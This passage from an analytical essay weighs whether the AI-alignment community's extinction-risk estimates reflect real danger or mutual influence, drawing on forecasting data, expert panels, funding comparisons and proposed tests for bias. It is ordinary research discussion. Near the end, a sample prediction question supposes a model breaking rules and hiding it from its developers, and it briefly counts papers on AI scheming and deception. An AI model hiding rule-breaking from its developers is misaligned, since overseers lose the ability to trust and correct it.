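Faster progress in language models explains all four results, so they aren't independent, and the experts' true advantage is much smaller than the 65 to 1 or so that comes from multiplying the ratios. On the Olympiad, the experts were about as far off as Christiano, whose forecast was 8%.

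The experts' lead also shrinks when other subjects are included. In climate technology, the specialists again expected more progress than the superforecasters, but this time they were less accurate. They thought a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 in 2024, the superforecasters said $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. Specialists may just be optimistic about their own technology, and that optimism happened to be right for AI.

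The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the people with the best short-range records were no more or less worried about the long-range risks than the others. The superforecasters' general skill and the experts' better record on AI are therefore both weak reasons to prefer one group's estimate (0.38% for the superforecasters, 3% for the experts) over the other's.

The superforecasters' answers suggest they should now be somewhat more worried. In 2022 they said their estimate of extinction risk would more than quadruple, to about 1%, if very capable AI arrived by 2070. Similar forecasters now think AI that capable is much more likely to arrive by then.

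### The current panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, superforecasters expected it around 2047, three years earlier than the experts did. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had also raised their expectations of AI's impact on society by more than the experts had.

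From 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years. The answers depended on how fast AI advanced. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work. These are the experts' medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*:

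| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid AI progress, the panel's experts put the chance of mass death at 10%, slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without knowing how fast AI would advance. The panel's estimate may be lower because its members come from a broader range of professions. The tournament's experts thought extinction was about a quarter as likely as mass death. At the same ratio, the panel's estimate for extinction would be about 2.5%.

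That is about a tenth of the alignment leaders' 25%, although their estimate also covered permanent loss of control and every other cause. A community that pushed its members' estimates upwards would produce roughly this gap. We would also expect it if the panel underestimated how fast AI is advancing, and there is some evidence that it does. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a 60% chance that AI would solve, or do much to help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This happened about a year after the paper appeared. In spring 2026, the median expert also expected that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and METR credited a model with 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

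Panels can disagree with one another too. The MIT study of 272 experts from 37 countries found broad concern about severe harm. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions within five years. The forecasting panel's answers imply only about a 15% chance by 2031 of an AI disaster that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Killing millions ought to be much less likely than killing 50, though the MIT figure may mostly reflect the weapons capabilities.

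The survey method may also have affected the answers. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a Delphi study, a survey in which experts usually see a summary of one another's answers and can then revise their own. This helps people correct mistakes, but it makes their final answers less independent than their first ones.

### Hinton and Bengio

Defenders of the community often cite Hinton and Bengio as people who reached the same conclusion independently, but both knew about the possible dangers of advanced AI before 2023. Hinton discussed them with Bostrom at a meeting in London that *The New Yorker* described in 2015. He didn't expect such AI before 2070, and when Bostrom asked why he kept working on AI, he replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Bengio has said that he read Russell's book on the dangers of AI years before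 ChatGPT, but that the danger didn't feel urgent to him.

Hinton and Bengio had heard the arguments and gone on with their work. They changed their minds because of the technology. Hinton had been trying to design computers that worked more like brains, and he came to think that digital networks had a great advantage over brains. Thousands of copies of a network can each learn something different and then share it by exchanging numbers, whereas a person has to explain things slowly in words. Bengio concluded from ChatGPT and GPT-4 that human-level AI might be much closer than he had thought.

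By Goldman's standard, Hinton and Bengio are better witnesses than followers would be, because a person who resists a claim for years and accepts it after seeing new evidence is at least responding to something other than the speaker. But the evidence was about how capable AI would become. Hinton's reason for thinking that capable systems might be dangerous is the third step of the basic argument, which Bostrom and others had been making for years. Hinton and Bengio probably reached the first step independently and took at least part of the rest from people who had thought about it longer.

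Their views also shouldn't count as fully independent, since the two have been friends and colleagues for decades and spoke out within weeks of each other. Anyone who cites them should also cite Yann LeCun, who shared their Turing Award, has much the same background and, as Field notes, thinks the risk is effectively zero.

### Company employees and Chinese officials

People at AI companies can see systems that nobody else can. Coxon's resignation and the petition that more than 1,200 employees signed suggest that many of them are worried.

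If AI company employees who want slower development are responding to what their systems do, their concern is better evidence than another argument from first principles. They also have a financial reason to stay quiet. But they aren't a random sample of engineers, since some will have arrived expecting trouble. Employees who joined as sceptics would be especially informative. Someone can also want slower development because criminals might misuse AI, which has little to do with AI taking over.

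Governments have issued warnings too. In September 2025, China released a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that people could lose control of AI.

The Chinese government is unlikely to defer to the alignment community, but Chinese scientists have signed joint statements on AI's dangers with Hinton and Bengio, so the community's ideas could easily have reached it. The government also has a possible political motive, because Chinese companies are behind and would gain if fear slowed the American ones down. On the other hand, a government that is trying to catch up has reasons not to frighten its own engineers. The government's framework shows that the worry has spread well beyond the people who started it, but it is little evidence that the worry is correct, unless Chinese officials have seen tests that others haven't.

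### Narayanan and Kapoor

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have read the alignment literature closely and still reject its conclusions. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything. A new method has to become a useful product, and then organisations have to reorganise their work around it. This is slow in dangerous settings such as hospitals because mistakes can do serious harm and regulators are watching.

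They disagree mainly with the last two steps of the basic argument. They think the important question is how much power people give an AI system, not how intelligent it is. A company can limit what a system has access to, check its work, and keep a person in charge of important decisions without knowing whether the system's goals are good. They would rather make society resilient, for example by improving computer security, than rely on restricting powerful AI to a few trusted groups.

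Narayanan and Kapoor's position has survived AI's recent successes better than predictions that progress would stall, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't give an AI system control of a power station. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder for them to explain. Hugging Face hadn't chosen to put OpenAI's agents in charge of anything, so its own caution about adopting AI didn't protect it. They could answer that this was a failure of ordinary security, which is where they wanted people to put their effort. But their argument holds only if those defences improve as fast as AI systems do.

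They have also attacked the practice of putting a number on the chance of extinction. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned down, but human extinction by AI has no such record and no accepted theory from which to calculate its probability. They therefore regard the estimates as guesses that look more precise than they are. A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%. If none of them happens, the result favours the second forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1, although their estimates differ tenfold.

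This objection undermines the superforecasters' 0.38% just as much as Yudkowsky's 99.5%. It is a good reason not to base a law on the difference between 3% and 10%. But it is not evidence that the risk is small, and governments still have to decide how much to spend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments must make policy under uncertainty, and favour measures that would be useful whichever side is right.

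Their independence deserves the same scrutiny as anyone else's. They became known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, so they would lose something by publicly changing their minds, as Yudkowsky would. They have at least made a testable prediction, which is that AI won't do much better than trained people, especially teams using ordinary software, at forecasting world events or persuading others to act against their own interests.

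## Has concern about extinction crowded out other work?

Critics of the alignment community's focus often care less about its risk estimates than about the work those estimates displace. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The essay *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes the editorial and asks why we shouldn't care about both. People can care about both present and future risks, but the time and money that researchers and foundations spend on one can't also be spent on the other.

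### Which harms count as safety?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that the problem starts with the field's name. They define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on biased hiring software, lost privacy and misinformation as well as an AI takeover. They think many safety researchers would agree if asked, but that in practice people in the field talk as if only future catastrophes counted. The AI Alignment Forum, for example, says it exists above all because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced.

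Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that the narrow definition separates work that belongs together. A language model can write hate speech and explain how to make a bomb for the same reason: its training text contained both. The definition also excludes some researchers. If two teams ran similar experiments on a current model, only the team that linked its results to future systems would get credit for safety work.

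They recommend that researchers on both kinds of harm publish in the same venues, that AI companies stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that safety funders consider proposals that never mention catastrophe. They respond to the fear that extinction would then be neglected by saying that work on it would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. They suspect it wouldn't, but offer no figures.

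Without figures, the definition can't settle much about money. Yudkowsky could agree to judge every project by the harm it prevents and still put extinction first. The point about shared methods is stronger but limited. Checking whether a hiring program disadvantages women requires data about employers and applicants, which doesn't help researchers check whether a model hides its aims.

### What researchers publish

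Most published research on AI safety isn't about extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases in November 2023 for AI papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers linked to 11 influential ones, screened almost 2,800 candidates and kept 383. Of the eight kinds of risk they identified, the most common was noise and outliers, such as mislabelled pictures that cause errors in an image classifier. The few papers on extinction fell under undesirable behaviour, the least common kind.

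The search terms partly explain this. "Robust" is an everyday word in statistics, so the search would have found papers by engineers who have never thought of themselves as safety researchers. The review also left out LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and most preprints, where the alignment community publishes much of its work. The review shows that ordinary reliability research is thriving in journals, but not how the alignment community spends its time.

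*How much of ML research is about AI safety* offers a more recent count. Its authors had a language model sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, using titles and abstracts. Safety papers grew from 0.3% of the total in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come. Fairness and truthfulness had categories of their own, so this is a narrower definition than Harding and Kirk-Giannini's. These are some of the topics among the 2,328 safety papers:

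| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Training models to behave as intended | 457 | 20% |
| Resisting inputs designed to fool a model | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Supervising models that know more than their supervisors | 164 | 7% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Biological risks | 3 | 0.1% |

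The third, fourth and fifth topics deal largely with misuse and ordinary failures, and make up about a third of the papers. Research on the first two can serve almost any purpose. A researcher may study interpretability because she fears extinction or for another reason, so people's motives can't be inferred from their topics.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at these conferences had a verified link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, although the count probably missed about a tenth of such links. Even if safety papers are displacing other work, most of the safety papers come from people with no visible tie to the community. Those people may still be following a fashion that the community started.

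The research that AI companies publish offers better evidence of neglect. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, including 1,178 on safety and reliability. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, and left bias largely to academics. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The companies published about 8 papers on misinformation, compared with 53 from the universities.

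Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology, but their data can't separate the two. Commercial incentives alone could explain the pattern. Alignment training made chatbots worth paying for, whereas a study of how a chatbot misleads patients might be used as evidence in a lawsuit. The universities did only slightly better, and 6% of their papers were on the high-risk subjects.

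### Who works with whom

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller looked for a split between safety and ethics researchers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 relevant papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. By their keywords, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 about both. Safety research clearly hadn't replaced ethics research, although two of the conferences specialise in ethics and supplied about 1,350 of the papers.

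Their headline figure is that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. This figure seems to leave out anyone who published on both subjects, because the separate percentages for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) combine to 83.1% only if those people are excluded. People who published on both made up 51% of the authors with at least two papers. The safety camp is also broad, since catastrophic outcomes were one of eight groups of safety keywords and the others covered topics such as jailbreaks, interpretability and content filters. The split is therefore a poor measure of how much people who study extinction work with people who study present harms.

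Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between safety and ethics researchers as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between the two groups. But when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still about 53%, so most of it reflects how much any such network depends on a few prolific people.

Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with the 21.5% expected if labels were random, which is a stronger sign of separation. But only 15% of pairs of ethics researchers could do so, so ethics researchers were, if anything, slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. Even a deep split wouldn't show that one side had taken the other's money, because researchers in different specialties, such as heart surgery and dermatology, rarely write papers together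 anyway.

### Do extinction headlines distract the public?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

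In the first experiment, the extinction items raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and of its ability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read the extinction items rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which hints at distraction but just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher among people who had read the extinction items, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones even after reading about extinction.

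A few frightening headlines probably don't make people care less about bias or job losses. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said cautiously that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, went further and called the distraction claim simply untrue.

That is too strong, because the experiments measured participants' ratings, and a participant can rate every danger ten out of ten. Money is limited, so a funder who gives one applicant $10 million has that much less for the others. The experiments also measured reactions to a few minutes' reading, whereas a student choosing a career may have heard about extinction for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the result doesn't settle what happens to funding,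 expertise and regulators' attention.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. But the competition between extinction and other concerns may happen among the handful of donors and officials who control much of the money, rather than among the general public, and they may react quite differently from survey participants.

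### What would the money have done otherwise?

The critics' case is strongest where the same people or institutions must choose between work on extinction and work on other harms. A doctoral student who picks interpretability might otherwise have studied fairness, and a minister's office has time for a limited number of meetings about AI. Critics also fear what Roytburg and Miller call "deferred justice", in which someone refused a loan by biased software must wait for redress until experts have dealt with superintelligence.

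Defenders reply that the causal argument is weak. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses each step. In one version of the argument, talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the worry. The paper concedes, however, that technology executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms.

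Executives may compete for policymakers' time more than alignment researchers do. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 37% of the witnesses who testified on AI in 2025 came from industry, up from 13% in 2017, while academia's share fell to 15%.

Defenders also point out how small the field is. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025. All the individual grants since 2005 that *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records total $763.6 million, about 0.3% of that one year's investment. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used a very broad definition of safety and found that safety made up only about 2% of AI research.

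This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the world is obsessed with AI safety, but not to the critics, who don't expect Nvidia's investors to fund studies of racial bias. The relevant comparison is with the much smaller amount of money meant for reducing AI's harms, and we have no good measure of how that money would be divided if nobody feared extinction. Some of it would go to causes unrelated to AI, since an effective altruist who stopped worrying about AI might well go back to buying malaria nets.

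Some work serves both aims, so they compete less than they appear to. Researchers can use interpretability to look for bias as well as for hidden goals, and the staff and software that test a model for dangerous knowledge can also test it for bad medical advice. But someone still has to choose which problems to study with these shared tools, and the Strauss figures suggest that companies seldom use them to study what happens after release.

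### Sharing a grant at 5% and at 50%

People with very different estimates of the risk can still agree on where the next grant should go. Suppose Maya puts the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people at 5%, and Owen puts it at 50%. They have $10 million to give either to safer hospital software, which would save 1,000 lives, or to a project that makes extinction slightly less likely. The expected number of lives saved by the second project is the risk, times the fraction of it that the project removes, times 8 billion.

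| Share of the risk removed | Lives saved on average, Maya | Lives saved on average, Owen | Who prefers it to the hospital project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 part in 100,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 | Both |
| 1 part in 1 million | 400 | 4,000 | Only Owen |
| 1 part in 10 million | 40 | 400 | Neither |

As long as good projects need money, Maya and Owen will fund the same ones. As the field grows and the best projects find funders, the remaining ones will accomplish less, and Maya will want to stop funding them long before Owen does. An inflated estimate of the risk may therefore do little damage while the field is small, but a lot once it is large.

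In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) found similar agreement in a model of an AI company that wants more computing power for safety research. The company can take it from its customers or from the research that makes its AI more capable. The same source required the smaller sacrifice whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed was 25% or 75%. The model starts from an assumed 5% share for safety, so it doesn't show how much real companies devote to it.

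Economists who have studied total spending on extinction risk mostly think it should be higher, even on modest estimates of the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appeal to the distant future.

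Maya and Owen would disagree more sharply about slowing AI down. If a long pause removed a tenth of the risk but delayed medicines that would have saved 100 million people, Maya would oppose it because she estimates that the lower risk would save 40 million lives on average. Owen would support it because his estimate is 400 million.

The level of extinction risk at which people disagree about building transformative AI depends heavily on the assumptions. In the main scenario of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), society should build it only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%, so Maya and Owen would both refuse to build it.

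A higher estimate can also make someone less willing to fund research. If Owen puts the risk at 50% because he thinks the technical problem is nearly hopeless, he may expect the project in the first row to remove a share of the risk only one-twentieth as large as Maya expects. He would then expect it to save 2,000 lives, half her figure, and might prefer to spend the money campaigning for a pause.

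Critics can fairly object that the first column of the table is guesswork. An auditor could check whether the hospital software saved anyone, but nobody can check whether a project removed one part in 100,000 of the risk of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* avoids this difficulty by assuming that the money removes the risk completely, which is how it arrives at a willingness to pay at least 10% of consumption every year even at the lowest expert estimates. Someone who thinks that current safety research will have no effect on future AI systems should choose the hospital software, even if they put the risk at 50%.

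## Which tests could tell distortion from justified concern?

Surveys of the alignment community show a lot of worry, but they would show it whether members had noticed a real danger or had frightened one another. A useful test must be likely to give different results in these two cases. Researchers have already tried parts of the six tests below, mostly on other subjects.

### Hiding the author's name

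*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a famous name helps a scientific paper. Two members of the team, the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and the early-career researcher Sabiou Inoua, wrote a finance paper and submitted it to a journal. The editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name.

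| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |

These figures come from 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, so the name couldn't affect who agreed to take part. This mattered because people who accepted an invitation naming Inoua gave milder reviews. The reviewers were anonymous and could not win Smith's favour. Huber and colleagues think many of them assumed that a distinguished economist's paper must be good.

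The same design would work for AI risk. Yudkowsky and an unknown researcher could write a new argument together, so that crediting either of them would be truthful. Each reader would see the argument with Yudkowsky's name, the other researcher's name or no name, and would estimate the risk before and after reading it.

Readers may reasonably trust an experienced author on points they can't check, so a large effect of Yudkowsky's name wouldn't prove distortion. The experiment therefore needs a second version of the argument with a serious mistake in it. Suppose that without a name, the sound version raises readers' average estimate from 10% to 16% and the flawed one raises it only to 11%. If both versions raise the estimate to 18% under Yudkowsky's name, readers have stopped telling good arguments from bad ones, which is what critics allege. If the sound version still raises it much more,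 readers give him some extra trust but also check his work.

Field's reading experiment can't answer this question because each of his four texts had a different author and a different argument.

Readers might recognise Yudkowsky's style, so the unknown co-author should probably do most of the writing. The answer format matters too. Grace and Young (2024), in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, polled about 570 Americans and found that people gave lower estimates when they chose from a list of ranges than when they typed a number or moved a slider. One of the eleven arguments, included as a decoy, was only that AI might contribute a lot to music. It ranked third for how "compelling" people found it, but third from last for raising their estimates. An experimenter should therefore measure changes in estimates, and include a decoy to see how much they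 change for no good reason.

### Paying outsiders to study both cases

In Trammell's model, the people who know all the arguments are mostly believers because everyone else stopped listening. Paying people to listen to the end would remove this filter. An organiser could pick statisticians, engineers and judges at random from professional registers and offer them enough money that nearly all accept. Half would spend several weeks studying the best cases for and against AI risk, and the other half would study something unrelated. The Forecasting Research Institute has run an adversarial collaboration that paid people to argue for weeks, but it chose them for the opinions they already held.

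If the community's estimates come mostly from selection, the outsiders' final estimates should be far lower. If the evidence supports the community's estimates, the outsiders should move most of the way towards them. An intermediate result would suggest that the danger is real but the community exaggerates it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a less careful version of such a test, and its results leave much unresolved. Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes in March 2026, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned and challenged him for about 35 minutes. Among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event, the average estimate of the risk if companies develop AI largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of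 the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

The paper gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift, which is strong evidence that the event changed people's views. The ratio would have been just as high if Soares had been persuasive but wrong. The audience had also chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote the paper. The result does suggest that newcomers' views are easier to change than those of people who already know the arguments, so a better study should question its participants again months later.

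The choice of reading material could decide the outcome. When Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. When they left the counterarguments out, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. Each camp should therefore write its own case and reply to the other's. Sempere complains that nobody has worked as hard on the case for calm as on the case for alarm, so it may be worth paying some sceptics to develop it first.

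The filter would return if people who weren't worried were more likely to quit. Suppose 200 people start and 120 finish, and that 72 of those who finish are worried, compared with 8 of the 80 who quit. Then 60% of those who finished are worried, but only 40% of everyone who started. Medical researchers deal with this by following up patients who stop taking the drug, and the organiser should likewise pay people who quit to answer the final questions.

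### Asking people where their estimates came from

Surveys could ask alignment researchers who first convinced them, which arguments they have checked, and what level of risk they would estimate if they ignored other people's opinions. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're (not) deferring to* recommends that people who don't have their own view say whom they are relying on, and suggests the same practice for discussions of p(doom).

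A few people already try to report their own views rather than defer to others. One forecaster explained in *Broad timelines* that they usually state probabilities close to their own view to avoid "deference cascades". Taking other people's opinions into account would widen this forecaster's range of dates and raise their probability that powerful AI arrives very soon. But the forecaster found the two views hard to separate, because their own had come from talking to many different people.

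One test is to ask community members for the estimate of existential risk they act on, the estimate they would give if they set aside other people's views, and their reasons. If deference has inflated the community's estimates, the second number should be well below the first, and the reasons should trace back to the same few people. Otherwise, the two numbers should be close, and different members should have relied on different evidence. The test could miss deference, because someone who absorbed the community's outlook years ago may sincerely give the same number twice, and others may overstate their independence to make a better impression.

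A good survey would therefore check people's answers against their behaviour. Before the results of an important experiment are released, each researcher could write down how much either result would change their estimate of the risk. Those who rely on the evidence should change their estimates by roughly the amount they predicted, as Ruth did in the earlier example when she learned that AI systems were easier to correct. Those who rely on a person, as Daniel did, will tend to wait until that person has commented. Old forum posts could also show what people believed before they joined the community more reliably than their memories can.

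### Following a field after its star has gone

The best model for measuring one person's influence comes from medicine and biology. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. It studied what happened to research fields after a leading scientist died.

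From a list of 12,935 elite life scientists, the researchers found 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their median age at death was 61. For each paper these scientists had led in their last five years, the researchers used an algorithm that compares titles, abstracts and keywords to find other papers on the same narrow topic. This gave them 3,076 small subfields. The algorithm ignored who had worked with or cited whom, so the subfields weren't just groups of friends.

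A subfield might grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to the death, so Azoulay and colleagues also needed a control group. They matched the dead stars' papers with papers by living stars of similar age, choosing papers from the same journal and year with similar numbers of authors and citations. This gave them 31,142 control subfields. Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. If a dead star's subfield went from 100 papers a year to 95 while similar subfields went from 100 to 90, it had about 6% more papers than expected, even though it shrank.

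| Papers in the subfield, leaving out the star's own | Change after the death, relative to controls |
|---|---|
| By the star's former collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, among the most-cited 1% of all papers | +38% |
| By everyone else, among the least-cited quarter | −3% (could be chance) |

After five years, the increase in papers by non-collaborators fully offset the decline in papers by collaborators. Most of the new authors came from other fields and had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere.

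The stars don't seem to have kept these people out deliberately. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the public panels that award research grants, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge a leading scientist. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited stars, but by only about 4%, which could be chance, after the deaths of the others. There were also signs that a star's collaborators could keep outsiders from entering a field. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 14% where few of the star's collaborators sat on grant panels, but didn't clearly rise where more of them did.

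A similar study of AI alignment could look at what happens when leading figures retire, change jobs, stop posting for a year or change their minds, instead of when they die. Researchers could compare the topics these people dominated with similar topics whose leaders stayed, counting newcomers and papers and tracking estimates of the risk. If a leader's influence had been keeping estimates high, they should fall after the leader withdraws, even without new evidence about AI, but they should hardly change if the evidence had been keeping them high.

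Statements by influential people can provide a similar test, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the evidence behind them. Anyone whose estimate rose in November 2026 could have been responding to Christiano's podcast interview or to METR's findings, which had also influenced Christiano. Before the next such interview, a researcher could recruit a panel and randomly assign its members to receive the interview, the evidence without the speaker's name, or neither.

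If newcomers published more in alignment after a leading figure left, the change would be hard to interpret, because Azoulay and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary biomedical science after star researchers died. The newcomers' papers in that study mostly didn't overturn what the stars had believed, and the newcomers wrote no more papers in total, because they had moved over from other subjects. Azoulay and colleagues decline to say whether society gains from a star's absence, because a dominant figure may help a young field build on shared assumptions. They also warn against applying their numbers outside the life sciences. Their study averaged results across 452 deaths, whereas alignment has only a handful of leaders, so a single departure would be weak evidence.

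### Registering rival predictions

Yudkowsky and Christiano's wager on the mathematics Olympiad is a model for this test, but they also wanted a question on which Yudkowsky could make a surprising prediction. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, they couldn't find a clean question that would resolve "before the end of days". One idea was to bet on the economy, where Christiano would have given a 25% chance that automation would produce four straight years of growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until the end of the world looked close.

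Luck can also make the answer to a clear question misleading. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the gold medals gave little information about progress in AI. The contest usually has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had only one, which was among the hardest since 2000. The other five were no harder than problems AI systems had already solved. With a more typical set, the same systems might have missed gold and Christiano might have won.

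Better questions would be about AI's goals and how well people can control it, since people who agree about its abilities still disagree about those. Suppose the worried camp gives a 60% chance that independent testers will find the next leading model breaking rules and hiding it from its developers in at least one in a thousand long tasks, and the sceptical camp gives 20%. That finding would favour the worried camp by 3 to 1, and its absence would favour the sceptics by 2 to 1. A neutral panel should decide in advance what counts as hiding.

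Over many such questions, a community with a sound theory of how AI goes wrong should predict better than the sceptics, while one whose fears are exaggerated should keep predicting more trouble than occurs. The questions should be varied, because ten questions about one model could all depend on the same training decision. Companies may also fix a problem because someone predicted it, which would make the warning look mistaken. And predictions about today's faults may be weak evidence about a takeover, since participants in the adversarial collaboration couldn't find any near-term question that they expected to bring their views much closer together. Still, outsiders have reason to trust a camp less if it can't name any result that would count against its view.

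### Changing the conclusion but not the quality

A community can also mislead itself by rewarding arguments for higher risk more than equally good arguments for lower risk. Comparing the LessWrong votes for *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* and a reply, *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, would be a weak test of this. The reply came from an AI researcher who said they weren't a regular poster and were largely "thinking out loud". If it scored lower, readers might have disliked its conclusion, not known its author or found it less polished.

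A fair comparison would use pairs of reports that differ only in their results. For example, two versions of a short report could describe the same experiment on whether honesty training carries over to new tasks. In one version it does, and in the other it doesn't. Grantmakers, forum moderators and people who hire researchers would each receive one version at random, score it and say whether they would fund the next stage. Afterwards, the experimenters would tell them that the reports were invented.

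Readers in a community that wants the truth should give similar scores to the version reporting that honesty training works and the version reporting that it fails. Lower scores for the reassuring version would suggest distortion, although a reader with strong evidence that the training fails would have some reason to doubt a report that it works. Asking readers to score the method before they see the result would avoid this problem.

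Real forum posts could add to the evidence if readers judged them without knowing who wrote them or how popular they were. *Modesty and diversity* recommends reading and voting this way, then revealing the names and forming a final view. It links to scripts that hide usernames and vote counts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. But votes are only a small part of what a community gives people. Someone who argues that the risk is lower might get plenty of praise online but no job offers, so researchers should track grants and jobs too.

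Some members already criticise arguments for their own side. One reader of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, who was worried about that risk, replied that none of the ten explained the worry very well. The experiment could show how common such criticism is, which a single comment can't.

### Combining the results

None of these tests is decisive, so we have to combine them. Suppose we start by thinking the community's concern is equally likely to be justified or distorted. It could be partly both, but two options keep the arithmetic simple. We then pay outsiders to study the subject, and most of them become worried. Say the chance of this result is 0.7 if the concern is justified and 0.3 if it is distorted. These numbers are invented, and real researchers should choose theirs before they see the result.

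By Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds by the ratio of the two chances:

1/1 × 0.7/0.3 = 7/3

The odds are now 7 to 3, a 70% probability that the concern is justified. If a second, fully independent study gives the same result, we multiply the odds by 7/3 again, which gives 49 to 9, or 84%.

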